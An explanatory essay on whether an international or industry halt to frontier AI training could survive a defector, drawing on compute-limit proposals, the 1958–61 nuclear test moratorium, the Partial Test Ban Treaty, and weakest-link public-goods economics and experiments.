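# Whether a coordinated halt to frontier AI development can survive a single defector

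## Frontier AI development and what a halt would stop

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. These models can write software, prove theorems and carry out long tasks on a computer with little help. A halt is an agreement by several developers or states to stop training more capable models, either for a fixed time or until stated conditions hold. The idea has been in public debate since at least 2023, when more than 1,000 industry leaders and scientists asked AI laboratories to pause for at least six months. No leading laboratory stopped. Bernie Sanders's Senate office cited the appeal as a precedent in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of the leading developers signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI down if that becomes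 necessary (Fortune, 2026).

What an agreement of this sort would stop depends on how companies make the models.

### How developers build a model

A frontier model is a mathematical function with billions or trillions of adjustable numbers, called weights. In pretraining, which can take tens of thousands of chips and last for months, the model predicts the next piece of each passage in an enormous body of text, code and images. After each batch of predictions, a program adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved them. The resulting model has learned a great deal about the world but is awkward to use, because it continues text and does not reliably follow instructions.

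Post-training turns the pretrained model into an assistant, or into an agent that works through a task by itself. Developers show the model examples of good answers, have people or other models rate its replies, and set it problems with checkable solutions, such as programs that must pass a test, reinforcing whatever led to success. Post-training used to take a small share of the computing budget and now takes much more. It can make a model noticeably better without repeating pretraining, so a halt that covered only new pretraining runs would still let developers improve their models.

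Researchers also run many small training experiments to test new algorithms or data mixtures before risking them on an expensive run. And the company runs its finished models (called inference) for its customers and, increasingly, for its own researchers.

### Why most proposals limit compute

All of this takes compute, meaning chips and the time they run. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) describe deep learning, the method behind today's models, as a way of turning ever more data and computing power into steadily better performance.

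Compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. As a rule of thumb, pretraining takes about six operations per weight in use for each word-piece of training text. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. An Nvidia H100, the usual yardstick for computing capacity (hence "H100-equivalent"), performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak and perhaps 40% of that in a real training run. At that lower rate, training DeepSeek-R1 would have taken some 300 years on one H100, or about two months on 2,000 of them.

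Those quantities are why most proposals focus on compute. Data is easy to copy, and a researcher who leaves a company can remember an algorithm, but several thousand chips are hard to hide and even harder to assemble at short notice. Scher and colleagues argue that governments could verify a limit on training because AI chips are expensive and specialised, frontier work needs thousands of them, and new ones come from a concentrated supply chain.

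A cap on training compute would not halt AI development. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, points out that AI would keep improving even under a cap below the amounts now common, because developers would keep finding better data and algorithms. The more thorough proposals therefore restrict research too. The candidates in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) are work that advances general capabilities, possibly the design of AI chips, and methods of decentralised training, which could let a developer spread one large run over many small sites. The paper sets aside the question of exactly where to draw the line, which is hard because the same experiment can make a model both safer and more capable.

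*The Closing Window* (2026) outlines a regime of compute limits and research restrictions. It says that if catastrophically dangerous models already existed, inspectors would also have to monitor inference (the running of trained models), either to catch forbidden workloads or to confirm that chips run only approved systems.

### Who works at the frontier

Frontier AI development in late 2026 is mostly American. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have the strongest public models, and Meta and Elon Musk's xAI compete with them. The main Chinese developers include DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, which release many of their models with open weights, so that anyone can download and run them. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in November that the American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (reproduced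 in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Other countries have few comparable developers, and Mistral, in France, is probably the best known. A halt would have to bind perhaps a dozen companies, nearly all of them under the American or Chinese government.

AI now does part of the research. Anthropic disclosed in June 2026 that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the company's code, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. IFP, a Washington think tank, divides AI research into software engineering and "research taste", the judgement of which experiments are worth trying, and finds the evidence of rapid gains less clear for taste. Some evidence of gains in taste comes from an open-ended AI safety project, with five to seven days allowed, in which Anthropic's models improved performance by 97%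 and two human researchers improved it by 23%.

Researchers still disagree about whether any of this has sped up AI progress as a whole. According to IFP, the research group Epoch AI had seen no recent speed-up in its own benchmarks as of August 2026. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) reports that in November the nonprofit evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development. Its estimate is more recent than Epoch's finding, but it covers only one company and only well-specified tasks, where automated research should produce gains soonest.

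A company that stops training during a halt but keeps thousands of copies of its best model working on algorithms is still doing research. It would come out of the halt with a stock of improvements ready to use.

### Halt, slowdown and ban

In public debate, the word "pause" covers several measures. A halt stops the training of more capable models, leaves existing ones in use, and has some provision for ending. That provision is hard to write. Finke reviewed a set of arms-control and environmental treaties and found none with criteria for ending the treaty as a whole; they mostly regulate how a dissatisfied state may leave. He recommends a fixed period, after which a new organisation sets conditions for resuming, with a right of withdrawal in extraordinary circumstances. He concedes that a fixed date lets developers who expect the agreement to lapse spend the time preparing for a sprint.

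Under a slowdown, training continues but capabilities grow more slowly. Amodei (2026) asked for this in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, adding that progress "will still seem fast". IFP proposes a version in which, once automated research crosses a danger threshold, companies would have incentives to move staff and chips from the riskiest work to safety research and new applications. Capabilities might still improve much faster under this version than they do today. Amodei does not regard a slowdown as a step towards a halt. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". Lifland (2026) quotes this sentence and disagrees with it in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*.

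A ban on deployment forbids the release or sale of a model, but its developer may still train stronger systems and use them in-house, which is where automated AI research happens. A permanent prohibition has no end date and usually covers a type of system, not just the next model. The usual target is superintelligence, which Scher and colleagues define as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks.

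### The forms on offer

The most demanding form of halt is a treaty among states. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have drafted one in full. A coalition led by the United States and China would forbid training above a compute limit (10²⁴ FLOP in the draft), track and monitor AI chips, and restrict research. People could keep using today's AI. The drafters accept that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

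A negotiated pause between the United States and China would need fewer signatures. Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and convince Beijing that the offer is serious, and then bargain hard for an international deal. Under this plan, if China seemed determined to race anyway, development would resume as slowly as possible without losing to China. Diplomacy has not come near this. In September 2026 the two governments agreed on a channel for AI-related incidents and a dialogue in November (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*). In November their presidents agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*), but neither step limits training.

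Companies could also agree among themselves that each will stop if the others do. Demis Hassabis, then the head of Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that he would support a pause if he knew that other companies and countries were pausing too. In "Pacing the Frontier", the employees doubt that any laboratory can stop first under "intense competitive pressure", as quoted by Axios, and turn to the government instead.

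A country can pass its own legislation without a foreign partner. The broadest American proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas unveiled on 23 September 2026. It combines three of the measures above. The bill would permanently prohibit superintelligence, pause development of the most advanced AI until a new federal Department of Artificial Intelligence has written safety rules, and from then on require federal approval before deployment (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). Individuals who broke the law would face up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face what the sponsors call the corporate death penalty.

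What a halt would stop depends on how its terms are defined. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence as any system that can match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity. Because matching humans is enough, this bar is well below the one used by Scher and colleagues, who would call a human-level system artificial general intelligence and reserve "superintelligence" for something far beyond it. The bill also covers less capable systems that have any one of six "precursor" traits, the first of which is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Del Schlangen objects in Reason that this would outlaw models already in use, since the sponsors have said that today's models can automate research. If Schlangen reads the text correctly, the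 bill is in one respect harsher than a halt, because it would ban possessing or running such models as well as training better ones.

Cappelletti considers the bill unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress. Casar has since spoken of a "skinny bill" that would target only recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that designs and builds better AI. An earlier Sanders bill, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passes safeguards. This would restrain the growth of compute but still allow training on existing chips.

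The domestic pause proposed in the Sanders–Casar bill would not bind a laboratory in Hangzhou. The bill would direct the US government to seek international agreements, but the pause would not depend on them, and Casar acknowledged that some people in the technology industry oppose it for that reason, according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

### The objection

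Their complaint is a version of the most common argument against any halt, that it would restrain careful developers and let whoever ignores it take the lead. People with very different aims accept the premise. President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", and concluded that the United States must stay ahead. Amodei rejects a full stop because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Scher and colleagues, who want a halt, write that if only cautious actors stop, the others will continue towards superintelligence, and conclude that the agreement must cover every country. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company might catch up in around six months, and that under a US–China agreement without global enforcement, somebody else might catch up in perhaps a couple of years.

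The argument is that if every leading developer stops except one, the defector, their restraint removes little of the danger, provided that a single sufficiently powerful system can do catastrophic harm or give its owner a decisive advantage. A halt may even add to the danger, because the developers most worried about the risks are the most likely to join and keep their word, so the one still working at the frontier will tend to be among the least careful. Customers, investors and impatient researchers have a reason to move to that developer. Because AI now does part of the research, a lead of a few months might widen by itself, while those who stopped are left with older models and become less and less able to respond.

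Each participant can foresee all this before signing. Axios describes the laboratories as being in a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would be better off if all held back, but each does better by going ahead whatever the others do. On that reasoning, the suspicion that someone will defect is enough to keep cautious developers from stopping, even if no defector exists.

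## Kinds of defector and three meanings of surviving one

A defector is any actor able to advance the frontier that continues while the others have stopped, whether or not it ever agreed to stop. This includes a government that refused to sign, a member that changes its mind, a member that cheats, and a company that trains models in defiance of its own government. The others learn about each kind at a different point and have different ways to respond.

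### Four kinds of defector

A hold-out never joins the halt. The others know this before they stop, so they can decide whether the halt is worth having without it. Finke designs his AI agreement around this case. He assumes that the NATO states and China have signed and that some state outside the agreement has a much smaller but real capacity to develop frontier AI. He expects the signatories to press that state to join. In case it refuses, he lets any signatory withdraw on four months' notice, because the fastest build of a frontier data centre so far took around four months. In his scenario, the outsider has just bought enough chips to train at the treaty's limit and is starting to build a data centre for them. A signatory that gave notice then would be free of the treaty at about the time the outsider could start training. If no capable hold-out existed, Finke would leave the withdrawal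 clause out.

An open leaver joins the halt and later announces that it is resuming development. The others' options depend on how much warning they get. In Finke's survey of treaties, START (the 1991 agreement on long-range nuclear weapons) required six months' notice, and the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required two years. During the notice period, the remaining members can bargain with the leaver, threaten it, or prepare to resume themselves. The leaver can also prepare during this period, and may have started long before it gave notice. Sometimes the others deny that it has left, as many governments do with North Korea's withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

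A secret violator claims to comply but does not. The Soviet Union did this when it ran a biological weapons programme after joining the convention against such weapons. At first the other parties know nothing, and later they may have only hints that could just as easily have an innocent explanation. The detection lag is the time between the violation and its discovery, during which the other parties cannot act against the violator specifically. Once caught, the violator can stop, deny everything, or continue openly.

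The last kind is a company or laboratory that breaks the rules of a state that is itself complying. Treaties can make the state answerable for this. Article I of the 1963 treaty on nuclear testing, which the US State Department reproduces in *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere, in Outer Space*, obliges each party "to prohibit, to prevent, and not to carry out" the forbidden explosions anywhere under its jurisdiction or control. The company's own government will probably find out first, and it can search the building, cut the power and arrest the directors, which no foreign government can do. Foreign governments hear of the breach later and have to judge whether the state failed to notice it, chose not to look, or arranged it. If the state acts fast, the only damage to the halt may be some lost trust. If it shields the company, the others have reason to treat the state itself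 as a violator. When an agreement is purely among companies, no government is answerable for a breach, so a company that resumes development is either an open leaver or a secret violator.

### What it means to survive

Surviving a defector can mean three things. The first is that the danger is still avoided, because nobody builds the system the halt was supposed to prevent. The second is that the other members still have reason to comply, because each does better by holding back than by resuming, even with the defector at work. The third is that the agreement's rules are still legally in force and most members follow them.

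Each of these can hold when the others fail. Suppose a defector resumes training, everyone else resumes in alarm, and all of the runs fail. The world has avoided the danger by luck, but the halt is over. Now suppose one company has trained a system it cannot fully control, and the halt has expired. If loss of control is the main danger, each additional such system adds to it, so the other companies may still do better not to resume training, even with no agreement in force.

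The Paris Agreement on climate change comes close to the remaining case, in which an agreement remains in force after it stops having an effect. According to Finke, observers widely believe that many parties are violating some of its requirements. New national plans were due in February 2025, but only 57 of the 194 parties had submitted one by September. The United States left, rejoined, and then gave notice again that it would leave. The agreement is still in force, but governments that miss its deadlines face little penalty.

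People who object to a halt worry mainly about the danger a defector would pose. But their prediction that one defector will bring everyone else back into the race is about the others' reasons to comply, and it can be true even if the defector poses little immediate danger. Something like this happened in 1961.

### The nuclear test moratorium of 1958 to 1961

Between 1953 and 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain set off 231 nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, according to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003). Fallout had become a public issue in 1954, when an American test at Bikini atoll reached about 15 megatons, almost double the predicted yield, and gave the crew of a Japanese fishing boat radiation sickness. In March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it was stopping its tests but would "naturally be free" to resume if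 the other nuclear powers did not stop as well, and the United States and Britain went on testing.

That summer, experts from both blocs met in Geneva and agreed that a network of about 170 control posts on land could detect most nuclear tests. In *Statement by the President Following the Geneva Meeting of Experts*, Eisenhower (1958) then offered to withhold American tests for a year from the start of negotiations, "unless testing is resumed by the Soviet Union". The suspension could then continue year by year if an inspection system was working and wider arms-control talks were progressing. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev attacked these conditions, declared his country released from its own pledge and resumed testing. All three powers carried out final tests during September and October.

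Talks opened in Geneva on 31 October 1958, and the Americans and British stopped testing nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union kept testing until 3 November, so the moratorium began with a defection. On 7 November Eisenhower announced, in *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons* (1958), that these tests relieved the United States "from any obligation" under its offer to suspend testing, but that it would continue the suspension "for the time being". The Soviet series had already ended, and none of the three powers openly tested again for almost three years.

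The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union never signed a nuclear testing moratorium. Each made public statements with its own conditions. In August 1959 the United States and Britain extended their suspensions to the end of the year, and the Soviet Union promised not to resume testing as long as "the Western Powers" did not, according to the New Zealand Press Association's *Atom Tests*. On 29 December Eisenhower let the American commitment lapse. In *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium* (1959) he wrote that the United States considered itself "free to resume nuclear weapons testing", but would announce any resumption beforehand. It would also continue weapons research and laboratory experiments. From January 1960, then, the United States only had to announce that it was resuming tests before doing so, but it did not resume for twenty months.

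France was a hold-out from the start. Its government said it would go ahead with tests until the powers agreed on general nuclear disarmament. Papers Past's *French Bomb* reports that in August 1959 French officials repeated that the moratorium did not bind them. France exploded its first bomb in the Sahara on 13 February 1960, and the U.S. Department of State's *Statement Issued by Department of State* (1960) called the news "not unexpected". France tested again at the beginning of April, around the time Khrushchev visited the country. The New Zealand newspaper Press reported in *Second French Bomb Test* (1960) that he told a press conference he opposed further tests by anyone, including France. France carried out a third test later that year and a fourth on 25 April 1961.

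The moratorium held through all of this. The Soviet pledge of 1959 had named "the Western Powers", which included France, so Khrushchev had an excuse to resume testing as early as February 1960, although France had never tested before and so arguably could not "resume". His government took a much harder line with Washington. In July 1960, when the Americans were planning a series of underground research explosions, the Soviet delegate in Geneva, Semyon Tsarapkin, warned that if they went ahead his country would feel free, and in effect obliged, to resume, the New Zealand Press Association reported. Moscow did not make an equally direct threat over France until May 1961. According to NZPA-Reuter's *Test Ban Talks*, Tsarapkin then argued that Britain and the United States were encouraging the Sahara tests and benefiting from the data, which both countries denied.

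On 30 August 1961 the Soviet Union announced that it would resume nuclear testing. The U.S. Department of State's *Editorial Note* suggests that the American government learned of the announcement through intelligence channels only shortly before the broadcast. The first explosion came 49 hours after the announcement, according to *Time*, and more than 40 others followed within two months. On 5 September President Kennedy ordered underground tests in *Statement by the President on Ordering Resumption of Underground Nuclear Tests* (1961), and the first took place in the middle of the month. American tests in the atmosphere did not begin again until the spring of 1962. The two countries tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962.

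### Why the Soviet Union ended it and France did not

The Soviet announcement put much of the blame on France, which is hard to believe because France had not tested since April. In the U.S. Department of State's *Special National Intelligence Estimate, SNIE 11–11–61* (1961), American analysts attributed the decision to the Soviet military's wish to test new weapons, above all for missile defence, and to the confrontation over West Berlin, in which Khrushchev wanted to look dangerous. France was not part of their explanation. They were writing about an adversary within days of the event, but Burr and Montford, four decades later, also describe Soviet military pressure and the moratorium's collapse during the Berlin crisis.

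Rivalry explains much of the difference. The United States had no reason to respond to a French test, because France was an ally. The Soviet Union had some reason, if French data really did reach the Americans, but France was still learning to make a bomb that the other three countries already had. The United States and the Soviet Union, however, measured their arsenals against each other, and either could fall behind if only the other one tested.

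The French and Soviet tests also differed in scale. France set off four bombs in fourteen months, and Time called two of them "near fizzles." Kennedy gave the Soviet figures in his broadcast address *Nuclear Testing and Disarmament* (White House, 1962). Fourteen of the autumn's Soviet tests were of one megaton or more, which brought the Soviet total in that range to 30. The United States had carried out 20 before the moratorium. One Soviet device exploded with a force of 58 megatons.

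France had also announced its plans, so both sides knew a French bomb was coming when they made their promises of 1959 and had already allowed for it. The Soviet Union gave two days' notice after preparing its test sites for many months, and since the moratorium covered only explosions, the preparations broke no promise. The Americans could resume underground tests quickly, but they needed almost eight months from the first Soviet explosion to resume tests in the atmosphere. Kennedy announced in November that preparations for atmospheric tests were being ordered, and these were still unfinished when he approved the tests in March after a long review. He also rejected the suggestion that the country could stop testing again and stay ready to resume. He said it could not keep its best scientists working on an experiment that might never take place, or hold large laboratories on standby in case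 somebody else broke an agreement. An AI company that tried to keep its training teams ready through a long halt might have the same trouble.

Even so, the Soviet tests did little immediate harm to the American position. On 31 August, the *White House Statement Following the President's Meeting With the National Security Council* (1961) described American nuclear weapons as "wholly adequate" for the country's defence. The intelligence analysts thought it very unlikely that new tests could change Soviet military capabilities within the next few months. Kennedy said the following March that the autumn series had not given the Soviet Union superiority. He feared the next series, which Soviet laboratories would design from the new data while American ones stood still. He also thought Moscow would take American restraint for "a failure of will".

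So if the danger was Soviet nuclear superiority, the United States survived the defection well enough in the first of the three senses. But it no longer had a reason to comply, and the agreement ended.

Some American officials had wanted to resume testing before the Soviet Union gave them a reason to. By July, Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, held that underground tests should restart as soon as it was politically expedient, and Brown, a Pentagon official, reminded the White House of this that summer. Moore, in *The British Government, Nuclear Testing, and the Arms Race, 1961–1962*, finds that the British government was very reluctant to resume and that neither the armed forces nor the atomic scientists lobbied strongly for tests, although Britain did agree to resume alongside the Americans.

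There may also have been a secret violator during these years. In July 1961 a panel led by the physicist Wolfgang Panofsky advised Kennedy that nobody could tell whether the Soviet Union had tested underground since 1958. There was some suspicious activity, but it was equally consistent with work unrelated to testing, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Report of the Ad Hoc Panel on Nuclear Testing*. The panel estimated that the Soviet Union could pull ahead only after three or four years of extensive secret testing, and judged that none of the American tests under discussion was so urgent that a reasonable delay would matter.

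The Americans suspected Soviet cheating for almost three years and kept to the moratorium, partly because cheating would have brought benefits only slowly. This suggests that suspicion alone is not enough to destroy a halt. But suspicion did some damage on the Soviet side. The intelligence analysts believed that in the spring of 1961 Soviet leaders expected the Americans to resume testing soon, and were waiting for them to do it first and take the blame.

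The case cannot show which of these differences mattered most. The Soviet Union was the main rival, and it tested on a larger scale, was better prepared and gave less warning than the other defector. There was also not much of an agreement left to break by 1961, because one side had declared itself free to resume testing and the other had promised to refrain only as long as the West did.

### The Partial Test Ban Treaty

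Kennedy concluded that the United States should never again accept "an uninspected moratorium". In January 1963 he postponed some underground tests during talks, but in *Statement by the President on Postponing Underground Testing in Nevada* (1963) he insisted that the country was staying ready to resume at any time. Ten months earlier he had said that staying on standby indefinitely was impossible, though perhaps he thought a short standby was manageable.

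The United States and the Soviet Union failed to ban all nuclear tests because they could not agree on inspections. Telling a small underground explosion from an earthquake might require a visit to the site. The United States eventually lowered its demand to seven visits a year, but the Soviet Union would accept no more than three. In July 1963 the negotiators left underground tests out and agreed on a text within ten days. The Partial Test Ban Treaty, also known as the Limited Test Ban Treaty, forbids nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, where each side trusted its own instruments to detect the other's tests. A party can leave on three months' notice if "extraordinary events" have put its supreme interests at risk.

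France and China refused to sign the treaty, and both tested in the atmosphere for years afterwards. The founders had expected this, and China was even one of their motives. Kennedy's advisers hoped that a treaty would increase the pressure on Beijing to give up its bomb, or at least isolate China. During the negotiations, Harriman reported from Moscow that Khrushchev's "first preoccupation" was his own battle with the Chinese communists (*Telegram From the Embassy in the Soviet Union*).

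The treaty lasted, in large part because it restricted the two main rivals so little. Panofsky's panel had already found that testing only underground would not seriously limit the range of weapon development tests the United States could run, though it would make some of them harder and more expensive. The American Joint Chiefs of Staff had opposed a ban but accepted this one on conditions that covered further nuclear testing and better monitoring. Since both superpowers could keep improving their weapons through underground tests, a French or Chinese test above ground gave neither of them much reason to leave. A halt to frontier AI would leave the leading developers no similar way to continue, so a hold-out that kept developing would gain on them.

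The Limited Test Ban Treaty has been very successful as an agreement, with 125 parties in 2017 according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2017). Its record in reducing nuclear dangers is mixed. It ended atmospheric testing by the two superpowers, which Burr and Montford call a significant success for public health, but it also contributed to the arms race by making underground tests routine. It did not stop China from becoming a nuclear power. France and China never signed, but both later abided by its terms, according to *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)*.

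## Whether restraint is only as strong as its weakest participant

The Partial Test Ban Treaty was worth having even though France and China stayed out and kept testing. The usual objection to a halt in frontier AI development is that, unlike the test ban, it would be worthless if even one country or company defected. Whether that is true depends partly on how separate acts of restraint combine to produce a shared benefit, a question economists have studied in other settings since the 1980s.

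### Sums, minimums and maximums

A public good is a benefit that people enjoy whether or not they contributed to it, such as clean air. Economists long assumed that the amount of a public good was the sum of everyone's contributions. In 1983 Jack Hirshleifer described other ways contributions can combine. His best-known example is Anarchia, a low-lying island protected by a network of dikes. As Cartwright, Gillet and Van Vugt (2013) retell it in *Leadership by Example in the Weak-Link Game*, each citizen decides how strong a dike to build on his own land, but the island floods if the weakest dike breaks.

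Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* illustrates Hirshleifer's three rules with the walls of a city. If everyone works on one wall and its overall strength decides whether the city holds out, the defence depends on the sum of their contributions. If the wall varies in height and the enemy can climb over at the lowest point, the defence depends on the minimum and is a weakest-link good. If the city has several walls and only the highest one matters, the defence depends on the maximum and is a best-shot good.

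Many real cases lie in between. Hirshleifer (1985), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, ranks the contributions from smallest to largest, multiplies each by a weight and adds the results. If every weight is 1, this gives the ordinary sum. If the smallest contribution has a weight of 1 and the rest have 0, it gives the weakest-link rule. Weights that fall gradually describe what economists now call a weaker-link good, in which the smallest contribution matters most but the others still count. For example, contributions of 2, 6 and 10 with weights of 1, ½ and ¼ give a total of 7.5. If the smallest contributor stops contributing, the total falls to 5.5, whereas under the strict weakest-link rule it would fall from 2 to 0.

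Any of these rules can also have a threshold. If the highest tide is three metres, a two-metre ring of dikes is useless, and a fourth metre adds no protection.

Restraint fits the scheme once it is measured on a scale. Suppose that without a halt every leading developer would reach a capability of 100. A developer that stops at 40 has then contributed 60 units of restraint. If two developers stop at 40 and a third at 70, they contribute 60, 60 and 30 units. The smallest contribution, 30, is 100 minus the level reached by the most advanced developer. More generally, if Y is the level without a halt and yᵢ is the level developer i reaches, then min(Y − yᵢ) = Y − max(yᵢ). Calling restraint a weakest-link good therefore means that the danger depends only on the most advanced developer.

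### What the islanders lack and a defector has

In the standard model of a weakest-link good, each participant's payoff is u = a·min(x) − b·x. The variable x is the participant's own restraint, min(x) is the least restraint any participant shows, a is the value to the participant of each unit of shared safety, and b is what it gives up for each unit of restraint.

Suppose a is 2, b is 1 and everyone is at 7. Each participant gets 2 × 7 − 1 × 7 = 7 points. A participant that drops to 6 gains one point from its lower level but loses two because the minimum falls too, while one that climbs to 8 loses a point because the minimum stays at 7. This makes 7 an equilibrium, meaning that no participant can do better by changing its own behaviour alone. The same is true of 3, and of every other common level, whenever a exceeds b. Some of these equilibria are much better than others, and a group can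 get stuck in a bad one.

Even so, Hirshleifer expected weakest-link goods to be well supplied. Nobody on Anarchia can free-ride by leaving flood protection to others, because an islander who skimps on his dike floods his own house.

A developer that continues during a halt also exposes itself to the danger, but unlike the islander, it gains customers, investment and perhaps a lead that no rival can close. We can represent this gain in the model as a private prize of 1.5 points for every unit by which a participant undercuts the others. Dropping from 7 to 6 now brings 12 − 6 + 1.5 = 7.5 points, which is better than 7, and dropping straight to 0 brings 10.5. What a participant gives up for each unit of restraint, b, has risen from 1 to 2.5 because it now includes the forgone prize, and it exceeds a. After the first participant drops, the others do better by undercutting it in turn. They all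 end up at 0 with no points, though each would have had 7 if nobody had moved. This is the prisoner's dilemma that Axios described.

The prize for defecting exists only while the others hold back, so everyone can lose by chasing it. If participants gave up more by stopping than the added safety was worth, even leaving the prize aside, they would be right not to want a halt.

Participants also differ in how much they value the good. Varian finds that in the weakest-link case, the participant with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost sets the level and the rest match it. In a halt, this would be the capable developer who least believes in the danger or expects to gain most from continuing. He also finds that as a group grows, a weakest-link system becomes less reliable and one that depends on total effort becomes more reliable, because a larger group is likely to include both a more reluctant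 member and a keener one. Leaving the reluctant developer out of the agreement does not help, since a hold-out lowers the minimum as much as a member would.

The other participants can try to pay the weakest one to keep to the halt. In *Public Good Agreements under the Weakest-link Technology*, Caparrós and Finus (2016) find that identical participants hardly need an agreement. Unequal ones would benefit from one, but it fails unless they can compensate each other. With the right payments, even an agreement that includes everybody can be stable. In their model, however, participants gain no competitive advantage by contributing less than the others. To keep a developer in a halt, the others would have to compensate it for the lead it was giving up as well as its costs, and it would have an incentive to exaggerate both.

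### Weakest-link goods in the laboratory

Hirshleifer's prediction held up well at first. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1987), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested all three rules, expecting the least free-riding under the weakest-link rule and the most under the best-shot rule. The results strongly confirmed this when players moved in turn. When players chose at the same time, they got only part of the way to the ideal outcome. According to Varian's analysis, taking turns should help because the first player knows that the second will match any reasonable contribution, and so has no reason to make a low one.

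Free-riding can be extreme under the best-shot rule, where only the largest contribution counts. In *What Makes an Allocation Fair?*, Andreoni, Brown and Vesterlund (2002) had pairs of students buy units of a public good under this rule. In the last five of 14 rounds, 61% of the pairs reached the outcome that theory predicted, in which the first mover bought nothing and earned $1.14 while the second paid for everything and earned $0.35. When the two purchases were added together instead, only 17% of pairs who moved in turn reached the outcome predicted for that game. The danger from frontier AI may also depend on the largest contribution, but the developer that makes it expects to earn the most, so developers are tempted to be the one that goes ahead.

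The early weakest-link experiments used pairs, but in 1990 John Van Huyck, Raymond Battalio and Richard Beil tested groups of 14 to 16 students at Texas A&M University. Crawford (1991) analyses their results in *An "Evolutionary" Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil's Experimental Results*. Each student chose a number from 1 to 7 and earned 60 cents, plus 20 cents times the lowest number in the group, minus 10 cents times his or her own number. If everyone chose 7, each earned $1.30, and if everyone chose 1, each earned 70 cents. A student who chose 7 when somebody else chose 1 earned 10 cents. The students could not talk to each other, and after each round they usually learned only the lowest number.

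The students' first choices were widely scattered, but within ten rounds 72% of them were choosing 1. The experimenters then removed the cost of choosing a high number by setting b to zero. In the first round after that change, 84% of the students chose 7, and by the fifth round 96% did. When the cost returned, choices fell toward 1 again, faster than before. But when the same students played in fixed pairs with the original costs, 90% reached 7 within seven rounds. In pairs that changed every round, choices showed no clear trend.

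So the students understood the game and could cooperate, but not in a large group. Raising one's number by one costs 10 cents and earns 20 if all the others go at least as high, so it is worth doing only if the chance of that is better than even. A student who thinks each of the others is 95% likely to choose 7 should choose 7 in a pair. In a group of 16, the chance that all 15 others choose 7 is 46%, so the same student should choose something lower. Crawford makes the general point that a small chance of low effort from each person implies a much larger chance that the group's minimum will be low.

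Several other teams repeated the experiment with groups of 6 to 14 and saw the same collapse, according to Devetag and Ortmann's survey *When and Why?* Later experimenters had more success when they lowered the cost of effort, raised the reward for full cooperation or gave players more rounds. Devetag and Ortmann conclude that coordination failure is likely to be the exception, both in the laboratory and outside it. That may be too optimistic for a halt, where restraint requires large sacrifices and even a single failure may be unacceptable.

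Cartwright and his co-authors let one player in each group of four choose publicly before the others. Some groups did much better, but most still did badly, which the researchers attributed mainly to poor leadership. A company that stopped first in the hope that its rivals would follow would be relying on its example in a similar way, with far more at stake.

In practice, participants may not know how much restraint is enough. Carlsson, Ek and Lange (2024), in *One bad apple spoils the barrel?*, put 580 students in Vienna into groups of ten and gave each student 20 tokens. Contributing tokens was costly, but every member of a group lost €15 if its contributions missed a threshold. In the weakest-link version each member had to contribute the threshold amount, while in the sum version the group's total had to reach ten times that amount. Some groups knew the threshold was 15 tokens a head,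 some knew only that it was between 14 and 16, and others only that it was between 10 and 20. Before the round summarised here, players announced how much they meant to contribute, but the announcements were not binding.

| Threshold per head | Average chance of success, weakest link | Average chance of success, sum |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 90% | 60% |
| 14 to 16 | 46% | 74% |
| 10 to 20 | 15% | 50% |

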